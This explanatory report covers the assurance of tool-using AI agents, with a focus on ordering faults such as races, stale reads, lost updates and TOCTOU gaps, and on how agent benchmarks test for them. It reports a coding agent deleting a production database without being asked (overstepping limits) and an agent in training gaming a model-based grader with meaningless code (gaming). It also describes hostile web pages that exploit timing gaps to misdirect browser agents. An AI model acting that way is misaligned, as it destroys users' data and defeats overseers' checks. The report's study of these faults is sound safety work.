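# Assurance of AI agents that act through tools, and how hidden concurrency faults are found

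## What a tool-using agent is and what assurance means

In software engineering, an AI agent now usually means a large language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model receives text and outputs a request for an action, the software carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. These agents write and test code, change database records, issue payments and reconfigure servers. Assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. Engineers have done this for decades on aircraft controls and nuclear plants, where programmers fixed the decision rules in advance and a reviewer could read them. In an agent, a language model makes the decisions during the task.

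Some defects in such a system show up in any careful trial, but others cause harm only when two activities overlap in a particular way. A system with the second kind of defect can pass any number of trials if none of them produces that overlap.

### The agent loop and its four parts

The companies that build agents describe the loop in nearly the same terms. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools with the arguments each one accepts, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The model cannot run the command itself, so the software runs it, appends both the call and its output to the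 prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a response with no tool call. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from request to final message, and can contain hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first outputs a request to run the tests, and three fail. It then requests to read the source file and the test file. Next it requests an edit and a second test run. The tests pass, and the model finishes with a sentence reporting the fix. Each request depended on the previous result, and no programmer had written the sequence in advance.

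An agent therefore has four parts that an engineer can examine separately. The model produces text, including requests for action. The runtime (Bolin's word is "harness") is the ordinary software that builds the prompts, executes the tool calls and returns the results. The tools are the programs the runtime can call, such as a command shell, a database query or a payment service. The outside world is everything the tools act on, such as files, customer records, bank balances and running servers. Other people and programs are usually changing that world at the same time.

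The runtime has most of the control over what an agent does, because it can refuse tool calls. Anthropic's development kit lets a developer approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's consent for the rest. When the runtime refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. In Codex, however, the sandbox that restricts file and network access covers only the built-in shell tool. Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own restrictions.

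Two properties of the model make this arrangement hard to reason about. First, the software samples each response from a range of possible ones, so the same prompt can lead to different tool calls on different runs. Second, the model relies on the results of the agent's earlier reads, which stay in its prompt and do not update themselves. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of several agents working on shared systems, calls these results the agent's "view". If an agent read an account balance of $80 ten minutes ago and the balance has since changed, its prompt will still show $80 unless the runtime triggers a new read or passes on news of the change.

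### Calls that read and calls that write

A tool call that reads returns information without changing the outside world. A call that writes has an effect, meaning a lasting change outside the agent. Lyu and colleagues divide writes into two kinds. A blind write sets a value that does not depend on the previous one, as when a program overwrites a configuration setting. A read-modify-write builds on the existing state, as when a program adds an entry to a list.

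An idempotent call has the same effect whether the runtime carries it out once or several times. Setting an order's status to "refunded" twice leaves the same status as setting it once, whereas creating a payment twice creates two payments. The distinction matters whenever a reply goes missing and the software has to choose between trying again and giving up. An idempotent call can still be dangerous. Deleting a database, for example, is idempotent because a second deletion finds nothing left to delete.

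Tool suppliers can declare these properties. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, defines labels for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeat call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. A client should assume that an unlabelled tool writes, may destroy data and is unsafe to repeat. But the labels are only hints, and a supplier can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The protocol's maintainers therefore advise developers to rely on network controls, sandboxing or other deterministic checks for any firm guarantee.

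Although the labels are only hints, they can affect timing. When a model requests several calls at once, Anthropic's kit can run the read-only ones simultaneously, but it runs calls that change state one after another to avoid conflicts. A developer who mislabels a state-changing tool as read-only removes that protection. The protection also covers only one agent's calls, so a second agent or a human clerk working on the same record can still cause a conflict.

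### A refund agent and the vocabulary of faults

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. For each request, the agent makes one call to read the order, a second to pay the refund, and a third to mark the order as refunded. If the order is already marked as refunded when the agent reads it, the agent stops. In the terms above, the calls are a read, a write that is unsafe to repeat, and a write that is safe to repeat. The shop runs several copies of the agent because it is busy, and a customer who presses "submit" twice may send the same request to two of them.

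The outcome depends on the interleaving, the order in which the steps of concurrent activities occur. In one interleaving, the first copy completes all three calls before the second copy starts. The second copy then reads the mark and stops, and the customer receives one refund. In another, both copies read the order before either has marked it, so both find no mark and both issue a refund.

This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on an order or timing that the design doesn't control. An operation is atomic if it happens as one indivisible step, so nothing else can happen partway through. Each of the agent's three calls may well be atomic, but the sequence of three is not. The gap between reading and paying is long because the model has to produce a response in between, and model calls take far longer than database operations. If the whole sequence were atomic, one copy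 would finish before the other could read, and the double payment could not occur.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines the standard terms for such defects. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. In the refund example, the fault is a design that lets another copy act between the check and the payment. The error is the out-of-date "not refunded" in the second copy's prompt after the first copy has paid. The failure is the second payment. If the second copy crashes before it pays, the fault and the error were both present, but no failure follows and the shop notices neither.

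A latent fault is a defect in a system that causes no failure until rare conditions trigger it. Avižienis and colleagues, who call such a fault "dormant", also separate faults that engineers can trigger at will from "elusive" ones, whose triggers engineers cannot systematically reproduce. They judge that most of the faults left in large, complex software after development are elusive, because they depend on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests that rarely occur. The refund fault fits that description because it cannot appear when the system handles one request at a time.

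### The PocketOS deletion

Agents in real use can fail severely without any race. On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car-rental firms. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token, found one, and sent a single command to Railway, the company's hosting provider, to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and removed live customer data.

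Published accounts disagree about which token the agent found. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that it was a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Crane's account, the closest to the event, describes a Railway token that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains, stored in a file unrelated to the agent's task. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also describes a Railway token on the user's machine. In both companies' accounts, a token meant for managing domains could delete a production database, but the companies disagree about whose fault that was. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower types existed, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

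Railway's API also deleted the data immediately, while its dashboard gave human users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Crane at first reported that the backups were gone too and that the newest usable copy was three months old. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Railway later recovered the data, which Crane confirmed in a post reported by Information Age, and it has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API.

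Much of the press coverage focused on a "confession" in which the agent, when Crane prompted it, listed the rules it had broken. This confession is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation. The token's powers and the missing delay are much stronger evidence.

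This was a failure of permissions and judgement, not ordering. The over-broad token was a latent fault, harmless until something used it for the wrong purpose, and the model triggered it by choosing to delete a volume. One agent made one destructive call and no other activity interfered, so making the deletion atomic would have changed nothing. The refund example is a failure of ordering. Both copies of the agent are allowed to pay refunds, and each decides sensibly from what it has read. A narrower token would not stop the second payment, and a human approver who saw each request separately might well approve both.

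### Testing, verification and assurance

Crane had reasons to expect the model to behave well. PocketOS was paying for what Crane considered the best model on the market and had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. But neither measure limited what the token could do if the model behaved badly. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the systems the agent calls.

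Three activities can supply better reasons, and people often confuse them. One is testing, which means trying cases. The shop could run its refund agent on a thousand sample orders and compare the payments with the correct ones. The procedure that decides whether each run passed is called the oracle. Testing has the advantage of exercising the real system, but it covers only the cases that the testers thought to create. If the test bench sends one request at a time, no number of passes can show whether two copies of the agent work correctly at the same time.

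Verification here means showing that a system meets a specification in every case the specification covers, though Avižienis and colleagues use the word more broadly and count testing as one form of it. The shop's engineers might specify that no order ever receives more than one refund, and then examine every interleaving of the calls that two copies can make. They would find the double payment quickly, but their result would be only as good as the specification. A customer who returns two items from one order in different weeks is entitled to two refunds, and a system that met this specification would refuse the second. Avižienis and colleagues warn that specifications, like any other system, are likely to contain faults. Under their definition of failure, a service can comply with its written specification and still fail because the specification described the wrong thing.

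Assurance is the broader judgement. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", and assurance supplies the justification. It draws on tests and proofs, but it also depends on how well the situations examined represent those the system will meet in use, which Avižienis and colleagues call coverage. Assurance is always relative to a stated use. Evidence that is good enough for an agent issuing refunds of up to $50, with a clerk reconciling the accounts every evening, may be far from sufficient for the same agent paying five-figure invoices overnight.

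Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They argue that testing is not enough and that engineers must also understand how a system works, how it can fail and why its most important properties hold. Engineers should set out the evidence and reasoning in a structured argument called an assurance case. This is feasible for conventional software because engineers know exactly how it works, but nobody has that knowledge of a language model. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore treat the model as an untrusted component, check its outputs from outside while the system runs, and judge the deployed system as a whole.

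They go on to call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem. Their two-page position paper has no experiments and does not establish so broad a claim, but the case for judging the whole system does not depend on it. At PocketOS, a token limited to domain names would have blocked that deletion whichever model sent the command. At the shop, a payment service that rejected the second refund request as a duplicate would prevent the double payment, whatever either copy of the agent had decided.

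## How correct actions in the wrong order produce a wrong result

Ordering faults are much older than AI agents. One well-documented example is the October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, which came from conventional automation that followed fixed rules.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, so the disruption spread, and it lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a latent race condition in the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), the directory where programs look up a service's network address.

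That software has two parts. A planner monitors the machines that receive DynamoDB's traffic and periodically writes a new plan, which lists the machines to use and the share of traffic each should get. An enactor takes the latest plan and applies it to DynamoDB's DNS entries, one after another. For resilience, AWS ran three enactors in separate locations, each working independently. Before starting on a plan, an enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It did not check again at each entry, which was normally safe because it got through the list quickly.

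That night one enactor met unusual delays and had to retry several entries. While it worked slowly down its list, the planner produced many newer plans. A faster enactor applied one of these to every entry, then started a clean-up routine that deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At the same time, the slow enactor reached the main entry for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its earlier check had been correct at the time but was now out of date. The clean-up routine then deleted the old plan, as its rule required, which removed every address from the regional entry. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB got an empty answer.

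The automation could not repair the damage, because deleting a plan that was in use had left the system in an inconsistent state in which no enactor could apply another plan. Engineers identified the DNS entries as the source at 12:38 a.m. and had restored them by 2:25 a.m., but other systems took until the afternoon to recover. One of them, which manages Amazon's physical servers, had lost contact with so many machines that its attempts to re-register them timed out, and AWS had no established procedure for this. The company switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could fix the race.

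Each component had followed its instructions. AWS had made every DNS update atomic, so that two enactors writing at once could not leave a mixture of two plans. But the atomic step covered only the write, not the earlier check, and the check-to-use gap, meaning the time between checking a condition and acting on it, had grown unusually long. If the slow enactor had reached the regional entry before the fast one, the new plan would have replaced the old plan there and the clean-up would have done no harm.

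### Two agents and a canary release

The AWS fault needed an exceptional delay to open a wide gap. In an agent, the model's ordinary response time is enough.

Lyu and colleagues measured an example on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which the Kubernetes software starts, stops and updates programs. Each program runs from an image, a packaged copy of its code. A faulty update had left three services running the wrong image, and a repair agent had to find every affected service and restore the right one. A second agent had to prepare a canary release for geo, one of the three services. In a canary release, engineers send a small share of live traffic to a separate copy of a service before committing to a change. The canary agent had to read which image geo was running and create a copy of geo with the same image. The copy would receive no traffic until the next release window.

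| Time | Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty update takes effect | geo and two other services have the wrong image |
| Before 4.5 s | The repair agent lists the services | Its list has three services to repair and no canary |
| 4.5 s | The canary agent reads geo's image | Its prompt now contains the wrong image |
| 6.1 s | The canary agent creates the canary | The canary has the wrong image |
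| 8.2 s | The repair agent restores three images | geo is right, the canary is still wrong |

Both agents reported success. The repair agent's closing check listed the new canary, but the model classified it as outside the incident. Nothing raised an alarm because the canary had no running copies and would do no harm until it began receiving customers in the release window. In a replay of the same workload, the repair came at 15.7 seconds, so the exact times matter less than the order.

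The usual test for such a result comes from database theory. A concurrent run is serializable if running the same activities one at a time, in some order, would produce the same outcome. Here, if the repair agent goes first, the canary agent copies the repaired image. If the canary agent goes first, the repair agent finds four wrong images and fixes all of them. The canary ends up with the right image in both orders, so the actual run, which left it with the wrong image, was not serializable.

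It is hard to find a bad step in this run. The agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each agent its own objects to change would not have prevented the fault. A second check by the canary agent just before it created the copy would not have helped either, because geo still had the wrong image then. A model more inclined to check might have looked at the canary's image when the repair agent came across it at the end, so Lyu and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that no stronger model would have acted differently. But that check would have caught the fault only by luck, and after it had occurred.

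Lyu and colleagues constructed this case as a demonstration. The repair task comes from AIOpsLab, a public benchmark of system-maintenance tasks, but they wrote the canary task by hand to conflict with it. They built nine other conflicting pairs in the same way. Without coordination, the agents reached a valid result in only 13% of trials. Because the pairs were designed to conflict, this figure does not show how often tasks conflict in ordinary work.

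### Four anomalies

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives faults of this kind definitions precise enough for software to check. Khan divides each agent operation into three phases: the operation reads shared data, the model generates a response, and the operation's writes take effect.

Stale generation occurs when, during an operation's generation phase, another agent changes something the operation has already read. If an agent reads an item at time *r* and commits its own writes at time *w*, the anomaly requires another agent to write a different value to that item at some time *u*, with *r* < *u* < *w*. For example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June, the traveller moves it to 21 June while the model is composing the booking, and the agent books a flight for the 14th.

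A phantom tool is one that was available when an operation began but is gone by the time it commits. For example, an agent might plan to send an invoice through a billing tool, but an administrator withdraws the tool while the model is still generating the request.

In a causal cascade, an operation survives even though it relied on an earlier operation that the system has since undone. For example, a hotel booking still stands after the system has cancelled the flight it was meant to match.

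Tool-effect reordering occurs when an operation issues two or more writes in one order and they take effect in another. For example, a confirmation email might go out before the payment it confirms goes through.

The double refund described earlier is a case of stale generation. The repair agent's actions in the canary case are another, because the canary appeared after the agent made its listing but before it made its repairs. The image that the canary agent had read was still current when it created the copy, so a detector that examined only that agent's calls would find no stale generation.

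Khan says that all four anomalies are closely related to ones in older database research. The setting differs in that the generation phase can last minutes, the set of available tools can itself change, and nobody can recall an email or a payment once it is sent.

### Lost updates and reordered effects in released software

The lost update, in which one write wipes out another, is a simpler fault than any of these. *Position*, a set of slides for a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives the example of two agents that edit different parts of one file. Both start from the same version, and whichever saves second erases the other's work. The slides contrast this with a fault that is easier to notice, in which one agent renames a function while another is writing code that calls it by the old name. That program stops with an error message, whereas a lost update produces none.

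Khan reproduced a lost update from deer-flow, ByteDance's agent application. Deer-flow uses LangGraph, a widely used framework in which the steps of an agent's work share a state. Unless the developer specifies how to combine updates to a value in that state, LangGraph keeps only the latest one. In May 2026 someone reported that deer-flow's to-do list was visible while the agent worked but vanished when the agent finished. A later step had overwritten the list with an empty value. Khan ran the same pattern on an unmodified copy of LangGraph with two items in the list, and both disappeared without an error. When Khan added the merging rule from deer-flow's patch, both survived. But the patch then clashed with another component that declares the same list in an incompatible form, and removing the patch brings back the loss.

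This is a real bug in software that people use, though it is not strictly a timing fault. The step that erased the list ran after the steps that filled it, so the loss happens every time, and Khan does not claim that it meets the definition of stale generation. A test on Letta, another system for building agents, did involve overlapping operations. Khan attached four agents to one shared block of memory and asked them all to add a line at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions vanished, as would happen if only the last write in each round survived. The load was artificial, but the software was unmodified, and Letta's developers warn in their documentation that simultaneous edits can lose updates.

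A single agent's actions can run out of order. One model response may contain several tool calls, and some frameworks run them all at the same time by default. One is Strands Agents, a kit for building agents in Python and TypeScript. Its developers advise using a sequential mode when order matters, such as when an agent takes a screenshot and then emails it.

LangGraph's standard component for running tools, ToolNode, also runs them in parallel, according to an answer in the LangChain forum thread *How to use Command in Tool without using ToolNode*. In the thread *How to specify sequential tool execution*, a developer, mhgrove, needed the output of one tool as the input to the next but found that the two ran at the same time. A reply suggested using a setting to tell the model to request one tool at a time.

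Khan tested this with a task whose five steps had to happen in order: create a database, set up its structure, load the initial data, build a search index and open the service to live traffic. The prompt described the task in ordinary language and did not ask for parallel work. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, requested several tools at once in all 30 trials, always in the correct order, but ToolNode ran them in the wrong order in 22. Llama 3.2 requested several at once in 3 of 30 trials, 2 of which went wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one tool at a time and never triggered the fault. When the fastest call finished first, the agent opened live traffic to a database that did not yet exist.

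ToolNode still returned the results to the model in request order in all 33 trials with several calls. A developer reading the transcript would therefore see the correct sequence and have no reason to suspect that the real order was different.

The experiment used real model requests and the real ToolNode, but not a real database. Khan replaced each tool with a timed delay, and the results depended on those delays. When all five were equal, nothing went out of order. The experiment therefore shows that released software has the fault and how the fault works. It does not measure the share of real deployments in which the fault causes damage, which would depend on each deployment's models, tools and delays.

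### Constructed rates and records of real use

In Khan's three workloads with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions. Khan designed the workloads to cover the range, so these figures do not measure prevalence. In the 1% workload, a planner finished before an executor began. In the 35% workload, three agents handled a support ticket in partly overlapping turns. In the 100% workload, an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either wrote to it, which guarantees stale generation. The results show that Khan's detector can tell these arrangements apart.

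Another study used six scenarios modelled on examples that framework developers publish for their users. In five of them, the agents had no shared data they could change, and stale generation never occurred in 500 sessions. In the sixth, three agents shared a workspace, and stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions. Khan did not design these scenarios to produce the fault, but they are still examples rather than records of actual use.

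Khan also ran the detector on a public collection of 1,242 recorded runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. Khan's software could convert 600 of them, and the detector found no stale generation in those, which puts the rate in runs of that kind below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. But few of the 600 runs had one agent reading shared data that another might change, so the fault had little opportunity to occur. The rate could be much higher in systems that let agents edit a common workspace, and nobody has yet measured it in production.

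Bug reports are better evidence that ordering faults reach working software, though they too give no rate. LangGraph stops with a distinctive error message when two parallel steps write to the same item and the developer has given no rule for combining them. Khan found that message in the issue trackers of 34 outside projects. This count excludes silent losses, which produce no such message. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) studied 409 fixed bugs in five agent frameworks and introduced a new symptom category, "Unexpected Execution Sequence", for steps that ran in an order the developer had not intended.

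The evidence is uneven. The AWS outage seriously harmed customers but involved no language model. Released frameworks for language-model agents contain real bugs, but the vivid failures of these agents come from experiments.

### The arithmetic of the gap

Agents differ from older software largely in how much time passes between checking something and acting on the result. A tool result is only a snapshot, as *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) emphasises, and the longer the agent takes to act on it, the more likely it is to be out of date.

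Suppose that other people and programs change a record at random, at an average rate of *λ*, and that their changes have nothing to do with what the agent is doing. The chance that no change falls within a gap of length *g* is then exp(−*λg*), so the chance of at least one change is

1 − exp(−*λg*).

If a record changes once an hour on average, a conventional program that checks it and writes to it 5 milliseconds later has a *λg* of 0.005/3,600, or about a 1 in 720,000 chance of a change in the gap. For an agent whose model takes 30 seconds to respond, *λg* is 30/3,600, or a chance of about 1 in 120. At a thousand tasks a day, the conventional program would encounter such a change about once every two years, and the agent about eight times a day.

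Some models are faster. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average of 1.7 seconds between a check and the call that relied on it, for an agent running GPT-4o in a simulated workplace chat system. The gap can also be much longer, when an agent acts on something it read many steps earlier. The table applies the formula to several gaps, for a record that rarely changes and for one that changes often.

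| Gap | One change an hour | One change a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 1 in 720,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 1.7 seconds | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 36 |
| 30 seconds | 1 in 120 | 1 in 2.5 |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 6.5 | almost certain |

These are the chances of a change, not of a wrong result, because many changes do not affect the decision. Khan measured the effect by giving agents the same prompt twice, once with the out-of-date value and once with the current one. Among the cases that the detector had flagged, an agent that reviewed a document reached a different verdict in all 43. An agent that resolved support tickets changed its answer in 18 of 33 cases, since the ticket often contained enough information. An agent that wrote text with little regard for what it had read changed course in none of 100 cases. To estimate the risk of harm, an engineer must multiply the chance of a change by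 the chance that the change matters for that agent's job.

The formula can also greatly underestimate the risk, because it assumes that changes are unrelated to the agent's activity. When a customer presses "submit" twice, two copies of the refund agent start work on the same order within seconds of each other. The order might otherwise change only once a month, but that average doesn't reflect the risk, because the same double press starts both copies.

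Replacing an out-of-date reading with a new one and asking the model again opens a new gap between reading and acting, about as long as the old one. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, includes a test with slowly moving balloons. The model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in every trial when it kept to its original action. When the software restarted the model with a fresh view of the screen, the extra delay made it fail in every trial. Restarting worked only once the screen had stopped changing.

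### Changing the state on purpose

An attacker can also cause the change deliberately. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) attack and have studied it in operating systems for decades. In a typical case, a privileged program checks that a user may open the file with a certain name, then opens whatever file has that name. Between the two steps, the attacker makes the name point to a different file, and the program opens that one instead.

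Lilienthal and Hong built a set of tasks called TOCTOU-Bench to see how often agent work leaves the same kind of gap. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which simulates banking, workplace chat, travel booking and office software. They removed the tasks that test a different kind of attack and those with fewer than two tool calls, because a gap needs both a check and a later use, and 66 tasks remained. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and found that in 56 of the 66, a later call assumed that something an earlier call had read was unchanged.

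That is a count of openings, not successful attacks. Lilienthal and Hong did not have an attacker change anything while an agent was working, and their labels do not distinguish a change that would redirect a payment from one that would only cause confusion. The share is high mostly because it is natural to look something up and then act on it, as any assistant does when it reads a calendar before booking a meeting.

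In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the danger more directly, with agents that operate a web browser. Their first example is an accident on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads shortly after the rest of the page and partly covers the area where a reader would click to continue. An agent that chose where to click before the advertisement appeared can click on the advertisement instead, because it now occupies that position.

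A hostile website can cause the same thing deliberately. Jiang and colleagues consider an attacker who controls a page the agent visits but has no access to the model, its prompt or the user's computer. To reproduce such attacks, they built test pages that change on a fixed schedule and ran ten popular open-source browser agents on them. They found the weakness across these agents, including both those that read the page's underlying structure and those that work from screenshots.

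Moving a button is only one way a page can change between an agent's observation and its action. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy an item if it costs less than $50. The agent sees a price of $45 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $70 while the model is producing its response. The "confirm" button has not moved, so the click succeeds and the agent breaks the user's limit. A one-time code can also expire during this delay. An agent that keeps retrying may then repeat the failure until the site locks it out.

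Jiang and colleagues trace the weakness to the way browsers work. A web page runs its own scripts and timers, and a browser has no standard way to keep the page from changing while an outside program decides what to do. The agent therefore cannot observe the page and click in a single atomic step, however carefully the model reasons in between.

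## Testing agents in simulated and recorded environments

Developers test agents in simulated environments, where a wrong refund loses no real money and they can restore the starting conditions as often as they like. They can also record a run and replay parts of it against new code. Both methods find many faults, but they easily miss those that depend on the order of events.

### The parts of an agent test

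*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the structure that most tests of customer-service agents share. Each test covers one domain, such as retail or airline bookings, and includes a database, tools that read and change it, and a written policy that the agent must follow. Each task adds a starting state for the database, a scenario for the customer and a description of the correct behaviour. The test software resets the database before every run, so changes made in one run cannot affect the next.

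A second language model usually plays the customer. If it improvised everything, the conversation might never reach the situation the test was written for. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents in a simulated bank, therefore gives the customer model conditional rules. In one task, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The customer model improvises the rest of its dialogue. With such rules, a test's author can change the circumstances at a chosen moment and see whether the agent adapts.

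The environment also has to be sealed off from real systems and from other runs, and developers need to check that it is.

### Oracles that read the state and oracles that ask a model

After a run ends, the oracle determines whether it passed. τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test, compares the final database with a known goal state. *Counsel* (2026) explains that the software also checks whether the agent told the customer what it had to, such as a price. For the shop's refund agent, the goal state might contain one payment and an order marked as refunded. The agent can take any route to that state, but a second payment fails the test because it leaves an extra entry.

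This kind of oracle takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it checks only the contents of the database at the end of the run. If the payment service keeps its own records and the test does not include them, the test will miss a double payment. An agent could also refund the wrong customer, notice, reverse the payment and refund the right one, and the final balances would be correct. The slides for *GAIA2*, a test built at Meta, call this "destroy and repair" behaviour and give it as a reason not to rely on end-state checks.

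*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind those slides, checks every write instead. Human annotators prepared the shortest list of writes that completes each task and noted which writes depend on which. The oracle first checks that the agent used each writing tool the right number of times, so a surplus write fails the run. It then looks for an agent action that matches each write on the reference list. Fields such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a language model compares free text, such as the wording of a message. Each write must come after the ones it depends on and close to any time the task sets. Reads carry no penalty because they change nothing.

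Froger and colleagues compared this oracle with a simpler one, in which a language model received all the agent's actions and all the criteria and gave a verdict. Both used Llama 3.3 70B and were tested on 450 runs that people had already labelled by hand. The write-by-write oracle agreed with the human labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it passed were correct. The simpler oracle agreed 72% of the time, and only 53% of the runs it passed were correct, which is the more dangerous kind of error because failed runs are accepted. A newer model might judge better, but Froger and colleagues did not test one in that role.

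An agent can also learn to exploit a model that judges its work. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent with an early version of their oracle, the agent learned to fill its final message with strings of complicated code. These messages contained no answer, but the judging model wrongly passed them because of the code. Adding a check on the message's style stopped this.

Strict matching can reject acceptable work. The Gaia2 oracle allows only one correct set of writes per task, so an agent that sends the right text through the Messages app fails if the annotator used the Chats app. This is tolerable when the instructions leave little room for choice. For vaguer tasks, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that several different responses may be equally acceptable, and that what counts as acceptable can depend on who is asking. Assertions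 for these tasks have to allow every acceptable response and still catch real failures.

### The tau-bench family

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024 with retail and airline domains. A later telecom domain gives the simulated customer tools too, so the agent has to talk the customer through steps that only the customer can carry out, as in real technical support. The current release, τ³-Bench, adds the simulated bank and a version for spoken conversation. *τ-Voice* describes the spoken version, in which agents listen and speak at the same time while doing the same kinds of task.

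The bank is the hardest of the text domains. Its 97 tasks require an average of 9.5 tool calls each, and the agent has to search about 700 documents to find the rules and discover some of its tools. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but under the policy for that card, its recent transactions mean the agent must cancel it instead. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt, and no model completed more than 13.4% of tasks on all four attempts. Searching was only part of the difficulty, since the best score was still just under 40% when Shi and colleagues gave the agents the relevant documents.

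Scores have since doubled. On the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, Qwen3.8 Max ranks first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking benchmark in its overall index with AutomationBench, which covers 657 office workflows across several business applications. An agent earns credit for each objective it completes, but a single breach of a workflow's guardrails cuts its score for that task to zero. GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 68.5% and completed every objective without a breach in 41.6% of workflows. The lower figure matters more to a business that needs the whole job done correctly.

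High scores on the older domains are weaker evidence of ability than they appear. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) tested models that had almost reached the maximum score on τ²-bench, the second release, on harder tasks generated for the same environments, and their scores fell. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that even the revised τ-bench contains unsolvable tasks and tasks with no single correct answer. In December 2025, Princeton researchers withdrew one set of results from their *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard after they found test questions in a file of worked examples that the agent could read. Shi and colleagues tried to avoid such problems in the bank by having two people who had not written the tasks check every goal state and work through at least one correct solution by hand.

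Even with this care, τ-bench would not expose the shop's double refund. Each task starts with a fresh database and involves one agent and one customer, who take turns. Nothing else changes the records while the model composes its next request, so the gap between checking a record and acting on it is harmless, however long it lasts.

### Environments that change while the model responds

Some simulated worlds have a calendar, but time in them advances only when the agent acts. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software platform under Gaia2, gives the example of VendingBench, where an agent runs a vending business and all new purchases arrive together each simulated morning.

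Gaia2 simulates a smartphone with 101 tools and twelve apps, including email, calendar, shopping and cabs. Each scenario has a schedule of events, such as an incoming email or a cancelled ride, which the software triggers at set times or after other events. The simulation's clock keeps running while the model responds, so if a model takes 40 seconds, any events due in that time occur. The software doesn't count delays caused by an overloaded or broken model service as part of the model's response time.

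A typical task in Gaia2's "Time" category asks the agent to message several colleagues about who should order a cab, then to order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The oracle accepts an action from 5 seconds before it is due to 25 seconds after. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1%, but scored 0.0% on the Time tasks. Froger and colleagues then repeated these tasks with the clock stopped during each response. GPT-5 scored 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%, so the models had often chosen the right action but taken it too late.

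These results are old, with the newest entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* dating from September 2025, and submitters reported their own scores. GPT-5 remains at the top only because nobody has entered a later model, so the leaderboard doesn't show how the models that companies now deploy would perform.

Gaia2 also tests only part of the ordering problem, despite its running clock. It measures whether an agent notices new information and meets deadlines, but it rarely makes something false just after the agent has read it. In the "Adaptability" category, a friend might reply to propose a different time for a viewing. The guidelines tell annotators to place such changes after the agent has finished its first round of work and reported back, so they do not fall between a check and the action that relies on it. In the "Noise" category, messages arrive at random and are designed to have no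 bearing on the task.

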